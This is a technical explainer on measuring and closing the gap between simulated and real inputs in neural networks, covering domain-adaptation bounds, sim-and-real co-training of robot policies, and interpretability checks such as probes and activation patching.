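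With a fixed network, it is best to test the suspected factors separately and together. If wrong brightness moves the centroid of the simulated activations by 3, and missing noise moves it by 4 at right angles to the first shift, together they move it by $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$.

| Change to the simulator | Remaining distance | Remaining squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 |
| Correct the brightness | 4 | 16 |
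| Add the noise | 3 | 9 |
| Do both | 0 | 0 |

Made separately, the corrections reduce the distance by 1 and 2, which add up to only 3 of the 5 units. They reduce the squared distance by 9 and 16, which add up to the full 25. Squared distances therefore make it easier to divide a gap among several causes, as long as the causes act in perpendicular directions.

Faults in a simulator often shift the activations in different directions, so their effects can partly cancel. If wrong brightness moves the centroid of the simulated activations 3 units to the right and missing noise moves it 2 units to the left, the gap from the real centroid is only 1. Correcting the brightness alone increases the gap to 2, even though the simulator is now more accurate. An engineer who tested only one correction would wrongly undo a good repair. Testing all four combinations, with each fault either corrected or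 left in place, avoids this mistake.

Trying many factors also increases the chance of a false success. With 20 irrelevant changes and a 5% chance of a false positive for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to help. A final measurement on real scenes not used in the search guards against this.

Deliberately adding a fault to the simulator is a good way to check that the measurement works. If an engineer suspects that the simulator produces too little camera noise, removing more of it should widen the gap between the simulated and real activations.

 

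*Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) deliberately altered the structure of a learned simulator and measured how far its changes in image features departed from those in real ultrasound images. As this measure rose from 32 to 303, the robot's real-world success fell from 98 out of 100 trials to none. FID could not explain the relationship, so an engineer who relied on FID alone could have missed a fault that made the robot fail every time.

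## Testing whether the gap affects performance

The most direct way to test whether a gap affects performance is to run the model in both domains and compare the results. *SO-101 Bench* did this with paired episodes, one simulated and one real. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Only the simulated episode succeeded in 57 pairs, compared with 10 pairs in which only the real one did. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated episodes but in only three of nine real ones. The paper attributes the poor real-world results on the bin tasks largely to the real plastic bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one and so moved too easily.

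A bin looks the same whatever it weighs, so a map of the activations for images of the starting scenes could not have revealed this fault. But real trials are slow, so it would be useful to predict real performance from activations, which require only unlabelled real inputs.

### A bound on the error on real inputs

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result that connects alignment with performance. It concerns rules that answer 0 or 1. Let $S$ be the source domain (here the simulator), $T$ the target domain (the real world) and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of rules that the model could learn, such as all linear readouts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

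$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the share of real inputs that the rule gets wrong.
- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of simulated inputs that it gets wrong.
- $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the divergence between the domains. For any two rules in $\mathcal{H}$, compare how often they disagree on the simulated sample and on the real one. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair of rules gives.
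- The square-root term allows for sampling error with $m'$ unlabelled inputs per domain. The number $d$, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the rules are. It is 513 for a linear readout of 512 units.
- $\lambda$ is the smallest total error, simulated plus real, that any single rule in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve.

Apart from the sampling term, the proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the rule with the smallest total error. On real inputs, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on real inputs at most half the divergence more often than on simulated ones. On simulated inputs, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives

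$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*),$$

and the two errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$.

Alignment reduces the divergence term, and the proxy A-distance estimates a divergence of this kind. If a classifier of the right form separates the domains perfectly, half the divergence is 1, so the bound guarantees only that the real error is at most 100%, which is always true. Perfect separation therefore doesn't imply that the model will fail. In the earlier example of the mug and the bowl, unit 3 separates the domains perfectly, but a readout that ignores unit 3 labels every image correctly.

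The bound is also too loose to give a useful number for most networks. With 512 units, 10,000 inputs per domain and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling term alone is about 4, while an error rate is at most 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 29 million inputs per domain. The bound is more useful as a list of quantities that need to be small, of which $\lambda$ is the one that cannot be checked with unlabelled data.

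### Perfect alignment with every real answer wrong

Adversarial domain adaptation reduces the simulated error and the divergence, but relies on $\lambda$ staying small. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case in which it doesn't. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −1/2 and 0 otherwise. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. A rule that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere labels every input in both domains correctly, so $\lambda = 0$ before adaptation.

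Now suppose a network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so they are perfectly aligned.

| Domain | Input | Value after the shift | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Source | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Target | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Target | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The rule "answer 1 above 1/2" is now right on every source input and wrong on every target input. No other rule has a smaller total error, because the two domains have opposite labels at every point between 0 and 1. Any answer is wrong in exactly one domain, so the two error rates add up to 100%. The bound still holds because the shift has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

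A map of the shifted values would show complete overlap, and a domain classifier would do no better than chance. If the network had instead replaced each target input $x$ with $2-x$, it would have aligned the domains equally well, and the same rule would have been right on both. Without labels from the target domain, the training objective does not favor the good alignment over the bad one.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that replaces $\lambda$ with the difference between the correct labels in the two domains. This term is zero if the same activation vector always has the same correct label in both domains, and then alignment and a low error on simulated inputs are enough to ensure a low error on real inputs. An engineer can check whether the labels agree by labelling some real inputs whose activation vectors are close to those of simulated inputs and comparing the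 labels.

### When the two domains have different proportions

Alignment can also cause errors if some answers are more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose every image shows either a mug or a bowl, and mugs appear in 80% of the simulated images but only 50% of the real ones. If the activation vectors have exactly the same distribution in both domains, the readout must label the same share of images "mug" in both, so its error rates in the two domains add up to at least 30%. For example, if it labels 80% of the images in each domain "mug", at least 30% of the real images get the wrong label.

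Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers partial alignment:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{\text{labels}} - d_{\text{activations}}\big)^2,$$

provided that $d_{\text{labels}}$ is at least as large as $d_{\text{activations}}$. Each $d$ is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For the mugs and bowls with perfect alignment, the formula gives a minimum total error of only 3.7%, so it can be much weaker than the direct argument.

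They then ran adversarial adaptation between three collections of digit images that differed in how common each digit was. In all four runs, accuracy on the target domain rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source kept improving. This fits the theory, though long training could have reduced target accuracy for other reasons.

The distance between activations can also predict accuracy poorly when nobody has tried to align the domains. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) tested one image classifier on many sets of corrupted photographs. Two sets had almost the same Fréchet distance from the training data (223.4 and 224.0), but the classifier got 61% of one set right and 47% of the other. Another pair of sets had equally close MMD values, but the classifier's accuracy was 67% on one and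 48% on the other.

### A study of robots trained on simulated and real demonstrations

Robot policies often learn from a few real demonstrations and many simulated ones, a method called co-training. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, investigated how alignment affects its results. Their policy has an encoder, which turns camera images and joint positions into an activation vector, and a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a movement. Training minimises

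$$w L_{\text{real}} + (1-w) L_{\text{sim}},$$

where $w$, the mixing ratio, is the weight of the real data.

The robot had to fit a nut over a peg, hang up a mug and put a mug away in a drawer. For each task, the team collected 50 human demonstrations in the target domain and generated about 3,000 simulated ones. They trained policies with mixing ratios of 0, 0.005, 0.016, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A ratio of 0.016 is equivalent to pooling the data, since 50 of the about 3,050 demonstrations are real.

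Besides the real robot, the researchers used a second simulator as a stand-in for reality. This let them change only the appearance, only the physics (mass, friction and size), or both.

Lei and colleagues made separate UMAP plots of activations from the part of the network that processes images and of the encoder's final output, which also includes the joint positions. With mixing ratios from about 0.016 to 0.5, the image features of the two domains formed similar shapes, and the final outputs overlapped. The team measured the similarity in shape with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance and the overlap with the Wasserstein distance.

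In most settings, policies with a smaller Wasserstein distance succeeded more often. The correlation between alignment and success was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, although in some cases one of the two measures was only about 0.4. When only the physics differed, the correlation was negative.

These correlations don't show that alignment caused the success, because the policies differed in their mixing ratios. The ratio affects both how well the domains align and how much the policy learns from real demonstrations, so a very low ratio could reduce alignment and success independently.

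A small neural network could still identify the domain from the encoder's output with nearly 100% accuracy in every setting, even where the UMAP maps overlapped. The Wasserstein distance may have missed some of this difference because Lei and colleagues normalised each domain's features separately before measuring it, which can erase a constant shift between the domains.

### Pushing the domains apart

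To test whether alignment affects success, Lei and colleagues trained another set of policies with a domain classifier attached to the encoder. They left out the gradient reversal layer, so training rewarded the encoder for making the domains easier to distinguish. The mixing ratio stayed at 0.1, and the target was the second simulator with different appearance and physics.

| Task | Ordinary co-training | Domains pushed apart |
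|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Mug in drawer | 0.44 | 0.415 |
| Hanging mug | 0.27 | 0.215 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.47 |

This is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlations are, because the mixing ratio was the same, but the effect is small. If each success rate comes from 200 trials, as it did for each trained policy in simulation, a fall of this size in the average has a p-value of about 0.07, ignoring differences between training runs. The extra training objective might also have lowered performance by interfering with learning the task, rather than by changing the alignment. A control with a classifier that predicts something irrelevant, such as a random label for each demonstration, would help rule this out.

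In a simpler experiment, the team trained a small network to map three numbers to two, using about 3,000 examples from one domain and 30 from the other. They controlled alignment directly by varying the distance between the domains along one of the three inputs. This distance explained about half of the variation in error, compared with a fifth for the mixing ratio. The network performed poorly both when the domains were too far apart and when they overlapped completely.

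### Disjoint, aligned and overlapping domains

Lei and colleagues explain these results with three cases. In simplified form, their analysis treats the policy's movement as a choice among demonstrations with activation vectors similar to the current one. Let $k_{\text{real}}$ and $k_{\text{sim}}$ be the average similarity of the real and simulated demonstrations to the current input. The weight of the real demonstrations in the choice is then

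$$\frac{w\,k_{\text{real}}}{w\,k_{\text{real}} + (1-w)\,k_{\text{sim}}}.$$

The following values are illustrative. They assume a real input and a mixing ratio of 0.1.

| Case | $k_{\text{real}}$ | $k_{\text{sim}}$ | Weight of real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Structured alignment | 1 | 0.02 | 85% |
| Structured alignment, few similar real demonstrations | 0.1 | 0.02 | 36% |
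| Overlapping | 1 | 1 | 10% |

In the disjoint case, the policy learns nothing from the simulated demonstrations. With structured alignment, it mostly follows real demonstrations but relies more on simulated ones in situations that the real data barely cover. With complete overlap, it cannot distinguish simulated inputs from real ones, so it mixes the two kinds of movement and follows the simulated kind 90% of the time in this example.

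Complete overlap between simulated and real activations is harmless if the simulated movements also work in reality. But if a real box is heavier than the simulated one and needs a harder push, a policy with no information about the domain will often push it too gently.

This could explain why the correlation was negative when only the physics differed. On two of the three tasks, policies also did worse when only the physics differed than when the appearance differed as well. Lei and colleagues suggest that the similar appearance made it harder for the policy to recognise its domain. However, their classifier could identify the domain in this setting too, so the information was present in the activations, but the policy may not have used it effectively.

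They also varied the strength of ordinary adversarial training, which pulls the domains together. Better-aligned policies did better without this training but worse when it was strong. This supports the idea that alignment helps only up to a point.

### Separating appearance from physics

In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer test of whether a policy needs information about its domain. Their robot pushed a T-shaped block to a marked position. In one set of experiments, a second simulator again stood in for reality, so they could remove the visual and physical differences independently. They tested each policy on 200 random starting positions.

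| | Effect of removing the visual differences |
|---|---|
| Physics differs | Success falls |
| Physics is the same | Success rises |

When the physics differed, adding a label to the policy's input that identified the simulator restored the lost performance. The visual differences had therefore most likely helped by indicating which physics applied. When the physics was the same, this information was irrelevant, and the visual differences only made learning harder.

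Wei and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the domain from the activations of policies they had trained for the real robot. Accuracy was 100% just after the encoder and between 74% and 93% at the final activations, so the networks kept much of the information about the domain to the end. Alone, this would be weak evidence that the policies used that information, but together with the effect of the label it is convincing.

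The study's main limitation is that it covers only one task, whose outcome depends heavily on friction. In a task where the robot grips an object firmly, a difference in physics might matter less, and so might knowing the domain.

### Results on real robots

If a policy needs both alignment and information about its domain, a method that provides both should do best. Lei and colleagues gave the policy an explicit domain label and used adversarial training to align the rest of the encoder's output. They tested each method on the real robot at mixing ratios of 0.016, 0.1 and 0.3, with 30 trials per task and ratio.

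| Method | Success over all ratios | Success at the best ratio for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary co-training | 104 of 270 (39%) | 46 of 90 (51%) |
| Alignment by optimal transport | 105 of 270 (39%) | 43 of 90 (48%) |
| Adversarial alignment | 103 of 270 (38%) | 43 of 90 (48%) |
| Domain label | 109 of 270 (40%) | 46 of 90 (51%) |
| Label and adversarial alignment | 141 of 270 (52%) | 56 of 90 (62%) |
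| The same, with blended predictions | 147 of 270 (54%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |

Optimal transport here means adding the Wasserstein distance between the domains to the training objective. The last row shows the results of averaging the policy's predictions with and without the domain label. The paper's text gives a success rate of about 74% for this version, but the counts in its table give 70%. Policies trained only on the real demonstrations succeeded in 25 of 90 trials (28%).

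Results at the best ratio for each task slightly overstate performance, because the team chose that ratio using the same trials. The totals over all the ratios avoid this problem and lead to the same conclusion. Neither alignment nor the label helped noticeably alone, but together they raised success from 39% to 52%, and blending the predictions brought it to 54%. An increase from 39% to 54% is too large to plausibly be chance variation between independent trials. However, the 270 trials of each method came from only nine combinations of task and ratio, so luck in training could still account for some of the difference.

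Smaller comparisons in the same table are much less certain. For example, with the nut and a mixing ratio of 0.016, the blended method succeeded in 23 of 30 trials and ordinary co-training in 17, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). According to *Physical AI*, reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, and more if the trials share a setup or an operator. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 real trials for measuring a single success rate to within ten percentage points. With 30 trials, the uncertainty is up to 18 points either way.

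*BEACON* (Zhang, Qi and Yang, 2026), an independent study, also found that the best-aligned policy was not the most successful. It compared ordinary co-training, co-training with an added MMD penalty, and its own method, which gives more weight to simulated examples that resemble the real ones. The MMD penalty aligned the domains most closely in the simulated tests that measured alignment. The average scores on three real tasks were as follows.

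| Method | Starting positions like those in training | New starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary co-training | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| MMD penalty | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Weighted examples | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The MMD penalty seemed to help in familiar situations but not in new ones. In one stacking task, success with the penalty fell from 8 out of 20 to 1 out of 20 when the blocks started in new places. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary co-training did better there, with 3 successes out of 20, but the difference is too small to mean much. Weighting had a more consistent advantage, which appeared on all three tasks.

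### Preserving decisions without preserving every feature

Simulated activations may not need to match real ones exactly if the model's decisions stay the same. For a linear readout with weights $W$, replacing a real activation vector $a$ with a simulated one $\hat a$ changes the output by $W(\hat a-a)$, which is zero if the difference lies in the null space of $W$.

*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to self-driving cars. Most driving simulators produce images for the driving network to process, but FlowSim predicts the network's internal activations directly. It starts from the activations for an earlier real moment and adds a description of the new scene, including the map, the other vehicles and the car's own movement. The rest of the driving network stays fixed and plans a path from the predicted activations.

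Wu and colleagues judge the simulator by comparing the path a network plans from simulated images with the path it plans from real ones. They report the average distance between the two paths, in metres, for a network called UniAD.

| Time since the real starting point | FlowSim | DreamForge (generated video) | SplatAD (rebuilt scene) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 s | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
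| 2.5 s | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 4.0 s | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The image-based simulators did better than FlowSim at 0.5 seconds, when they could use real images of the preceding moments. From 1.5 seconds on, they had to use simulated images of those moments too, and FlowSim did better than DreamForge and about as well as SplatAD. (SplatAD rebuilds recorded scenes and doesn't predict future ones, so its last three results are the same.) FlowSim was also faster, taking 0.04 seconds per step compared with 0.13 for SplatAD and at least 92 for DreamForge. With a second driving network, TransFuser, FlowSim's paths were 0.38 m from the real-image paths after half a second, compared with 0.61 m for another image-based simulator.

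In Wu and colleagues' examples, FlowSim's activations look smoother than real ones, but the network's outputs are similar. They conclude that a simulator can preserve driving decisions without reproducing every variation in the features. The numbers support this only roughly, because an average difference of half a metre could matter on a narrow road.

The comparison measures agreement with the network's usual behaviour, so a simulator would score well for reproducing the network's mistakes. Because FlowSim replaces the part of the network that processes images, it cannot directly test how that part would handle glare, fog or a dirty lens. FlowSim also has to be trained separately for each driving network.

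### When to close a gap

Whether to close a gap depends on how it affects performance on real inputs and on whether the same situation requires the same output in simulation and in reality.

| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model does as well on real inputs as on matched simulated ones | Leave the gap alone |
| The model does worse on real inputs, and the correct output is the same in both domains | Close the gap, comparing like with like |
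| The correct output differs, and training includes real examples | Give the model a domain label and align what the domains have in common |
| The correct output differs, and all the training is in simulation | Correct the simulator's physics or vary it during training |

The first row applies only if there were enough real trials to detect a performance loss that would matter in use. It covers only the conditions in those trials, so the engineer should check again if the robot moves to a new site.

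The second row covers most differences in lighting, texture and camera noise. In the drone study, the camera's colour balance didn't affect what counted as an obstacle. The row also covers simulated examples that are too easy or too uniform, which may have been part of the problem in the Euclid search for lenses. Comparing like with like means aligning simulated mugs with real mugs and simulated bowls with real bowls, so that different proportions of each don't cause errors. If closing the gap on the map doesn't change performance on real inputs, the engineer should look for another cause.

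A domain label is easy to supply because the engineer always knows whether the robot is real, but it helps only if the policy has been trained on both domains. A policy trained entirely in simulation has had no data on how a real box responds to a push, so it can't make use of a label indicating that the box is real.

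## What a map can say about a single decision

After a failure, an engineer may want to know why the network made one particular decision, which success rates can't explain because they average over many trials. Even if the input lies in a separate cluster of real points on the map, the gap between the domains may not be the cause, because a point's position reflects the layer's activations as a whole, while the decision depends only on how the rest of the network uses them.

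### Distance on the map and change in the score

A linear readout multiplies an activation vector $h$ by weights $w$ to get a score, $w\cdot h$. If the vector changes by $\Delta h$, the score changes by $w\cdot\Delta h$. Suppose a layer has two units, the weights are $w = (0, 1)$, and the network outputs "yes" when the score is above 0. An input with activations (1, 0.3) has a score of 0.3, so the output is "yes".

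| Move from (1, 0.3) | Distance on the map | Change in score | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To (9, 0.3) | 8 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| To (1, −0.1) | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 | No |

The first move is 20 times as long as the second, but only the second changes the answer. This map shows both units, so the projection has lost nothing, but the map does not show $w$.

Two networks can also have very different maps and make identical decisions. If unit 2's activations were 100 times as large and its weight 100 times as small, every score would be the same, but unit 2 would dominate the map. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove how much freedom this allows in networks with two linear layers, $W_1$ and $W_2$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

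$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1) = W_2W_1,$$

so the outputs stay the same while the activations between the layers change. They even chose weights that arranged the activations in the shape of an elephant without affecting the network's answers on its task, which was to place items in a hierarchy.

Trained networks are usually less arbitrary than this. Braun and colleagues also show that a network has much less freedom if its outputs must stay accurate when its weights change slightly. Its activations then have to reflect the structure of the task.

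### Splitting a difference into used and ignored parts

For a linear readout, an engineer can divide the difference between two activation vectors into a part that affects the score and a part that doesn't:

$$\Delta h = \frac{w\cdot\Delta h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w + \Delta h_{\text{ignored}}.$$

In the earlier example of the mug and the bowl, the real mug's vector minus the simulated mug's is (−0.1, 0.1, 0.7), which has a squared length of 0.51. How much of this difference affects the decision depends on the readout.

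| Readout | Change in score | Squared length of the used part |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 − unit 2 | −0.2 | 0.02 (4%) |
| Unit 1 − unit 2 − unit 3 | −0.9 | 0.27 (53%) |

The map is the same in both cases. With more than two labels, $w$ should be the difference between the weights for the two labels being compared, such as "mug" and "bowl".

The change in score is also the sum of the individual units' contributions, $w_j\Delta h_j$. A unit with a large weight matters only if its activation also changes. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about features in general. An engineer could therefore plot $w_jh_j$ for each unit instead of $h_j$. *Explanation Shift* (2023) illustrates the advantage with a linear model that gives one of its three inputs a weight of zero. When that input shifts, its contribution to the prediction stays at zero.

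Contributions can still cancel. If one group of units raises the score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, both groups stand out on a plot of contributions, but the score doesn't change. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) found partial cancellation after changing the background texture in photographs of pets. Blurring the photographs increased the relative cancellation, yet a measure of the background's total effect rose by about 60%, and accuracy fell from 88% to 26%. So stronger cancellation doesn't necessarily make a network less sensitive to the background.

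In another image network, Shu reduced how strongly a fixed group of 384 units responded to the background change. The background then affected the choice between one pair of classes more and the choice between another pair less. The changes were tiny, less than 0.001 in score, but they illustrate that a unit's role depends on which decision the engineer is trying to explain.

This split needs a second input for comparison. A paired simulated image is a natural choice, but a different image would give a different $\Delta h$ and so a different account of the same decision.

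### Earlier layers

The computation after an earlier layer is non-linear, so no single $w$ applies to every input. For a small change, the gradient of the score, $\nabla s(h)$, takes the place of $w$:

$$\Delta s \approx \nabla s(h)\cdot\Delta h.$$

Suppose the later layers compute the score $s = h_2 - \max(0, h_1-5)$. At $(h_1, h_2) = (1, 0.3)$, the gradient is (0, 1), the same as the weights in the first example. The gradient predicts no change in the score for a move to (9, 0.3), but the score actually falls from 0.3 to −3.7 because $h_1$ passes 5. The gap between simulated and real inputs may well be too large for the gradient to be accurate, so it is best to use the gradient to choose candidate activations, then run the later layers with those activations changed.

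Moving activations the same distance can also change the output by very different amounts. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed a language model's activations after the first layer from those for one text to those for another. The output hardly changed within some regions but changed sharply at the boundaries between them. These boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. Two inputs close together on a map could be on opposite sides of a boundary.

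### Information that is present and information that is used

If a domain classifier can separate simulated from real activations at a layer, that layer contains information about the domain. The network uses this information only if changing it would change the output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never use.

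In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested this distinction in a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They started with a probe, a small classifier that read the model's activations for information about truth. They used another network to break the activations down into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features in one ranking were also among the top features in the other.

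They then removed features and let the model continue. Removing features on both lists changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

Part of this difference is expected, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly by how sensitive the answer was to them. The difference was also smaller when they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half (12% compared with 8.5%). Still, the probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which features mattered.

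Information may not have the most effect in the layers where it is easiest to detect. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on a single direction was informative throughout the early and middle layers of one model, but changing the activations along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5. In a second model, information was easy to detect in some layers, but changing the activations along a single direction had no effect.

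A network can also contain useful information that it doesn't use. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that new classifiers trained on intermediate layers often did better on shifted data than a retrained last layer. The last hidden layer also tended to exaggerate the shift. If real inputs separate from simulated ones in that layer, a new classifier trained on an earlier layer may recover some of the lost accuracy.

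### Simple features can dominate the map

A map can also hide the feature that determined a decision. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two unrelated features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was whether one particular entry was 1, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to compute both perfectly on new lists.

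A linear readout produced both answers from the last hidden layer. But *Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), found that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for only about 5%. On a PCA map, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy answer, with no visible sign of the hard one. With only the first two principal components, the readout still got every easy answer right but did no better than guessing on the hard ones. It needed at least four components to do better than that.

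The network still used the hidden feature. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference between activations with and without each feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This could reverse every hard answer without changing any easy ones, and vice versa. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller change because the hard feature accounted for less of the variance.

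t-SNE showed the hard feature better than PCA when there was only one easy feature, but it also failed once there were several. For a robot, the equivalent might be a map that clusters by lighting and room while the network's decision depends on whether the gripper is touching the mug.

Learning order explains part of the imbalance. Networks usually learn simple features first, and training on the hard question first narrowed the gap. Rare features also accounted for less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. But simple features don't always dominate. In one experiment with images, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while networks with shortcut connections between layers represented shape most strongly, even though both learned colour more easily.

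Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't solve the problem. The small network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer are irrelevant to its answers, and many contain only noise. Lampinen and colleagues accept that the strong features are real and affect behaviour, but they worry that researchers may study whatever is easiest to detect and miss the rest.

### Simplified accounts that fail on new data

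Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) had already found a related problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small language models to predict the correct closing bracket in sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models use internal vectors that determine how much weight each earlier bracket gets.

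Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors with a method similar to PCA, using examples from the training data, and ran the model with the simplified versions. Four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all the original model's predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers.

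Simplifying a model can also make it look better than it is. When the team put all the weight on the highest-scoring bracket, the simplified model closely matched the original, except that it was slightly more accurate on brackets nested more deeply than those in training.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on Java code. For names that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one component left 75% of the correct predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in other programming languages. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting. The models were small, and the team simplified only one part at a time. They suggest that including shifted data when fitting the simplification might help, but the later results on easy and hard features suggest that the simplification could still lose a weak feature.

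A map fitted only to simulated inputs has the same weakness. In the mug and bowl example, reconstructing the two simulated vectors from their single principal component reproduces them exactly, so the decisions stay the same. With the readout that subtracts both unit 2 and unit 3, the real mug's score is −0.3, or "bowl", but reconstructing its vector from the simulated component changes the score to 0.50, or "mug".

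An engineer can check whether the components on a PCA map preserve the network's decisions by reconstructing the activations from those components, running the rest of the network and counting how many decisions change. The check should include both real and simulated inputs. Standard t-SNE and UMAP plots don't allow this test because there is no exact way to convert a map position back to an activation vector.

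### Replacing or removing the domain component

To test whether the domain difference affected a decision, an engineer can change that part of the activation vector and run the rest of the network. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1 that separates the domains, such as the line between their centroids. Setting a real input's position along $u$ to the simulated average gives

$$h' = h - \big(u\cdot(h-c_{\text{sim}})\big)u.$$

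In the mug and bowl example, $u$ is unit 3, and its simulated average is 0.15. With the readout that subtracts unit 3, the real mug's score rises from −0.3 to 0.45 and the label changes to "mug", so the domain component caused the error. With the readout that ignores unit 3, the score stays at 0.6.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes three common replacements for an activation: zero, its average over a dataset, or its value for another input. The paper demonstrates the third on a sound classifier. While the classifier processed a recording of rain, the output of one early module was replaced with that module's output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. This raised the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the prediction.

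If the two sets differ in content, removing $u$ will also remove information about the content, so it helps to match their content first. Useful controls include applying the same change to simulated inputs and removing a random direction. Cirillo and colleagues also warn that a component can have a large effect on one set of inputs and almost none on another, so a result for one image may not apply to the whole cluster.

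### Activations that no real input would produce

Changing part of an activation vector can create a combination that never occurs naturally. Suppose the mug network has a fourth unit that is 0 for every image, and the readout computes the score as unit 1 minus unit 2 minus three times unit 4. Unit 3 separates the domains but has no effect on the score.

An engineer chooses a direction halfway between units 3 and 4, which separates the domains because it includes unit 3. Copying the real mug's position along this direction into the simulated mug's vector raises both units by 0.35. The score falls from 0.8 to −0.25, and the label changes from "mug" to "bowl". The engineer would wrongly conclude that the domain difference makes the network label mugs as bowls. The label changes because the copy sets unit 4 to 0.35, a value that no image produces. Copying the real values of both units would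 leave unit 4 at 0 and the score at 0.8.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports a similar case in a language model. The researchers changed the model's activations along a direction that distinguished two kinds of sentence. The part of the direction that did most of the distinguishing had no connection to the output, and the effect came from another part that is normally almost inactive. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes that interpretation.

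One safeguard is to compare the effect of the partial change with the effect of copying the whole activation vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the four-unit example, copying the chosen part of the real mug's vector changes the simulated mug's score by −1.05, copying the rest changes it by +0.85, and copying the whole vector changes it by only −0.2.

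In practice, copying one learned direction can also move a network's answer much further than copying the whole vector. In a small language model that judged film reviews, it moved the answer about three times as far. The training method had rewarded larger effects, and changing only this objective, to match the effect of copying the whole vector, removed most of the excess. The size of an effect is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents what the network normally uses.

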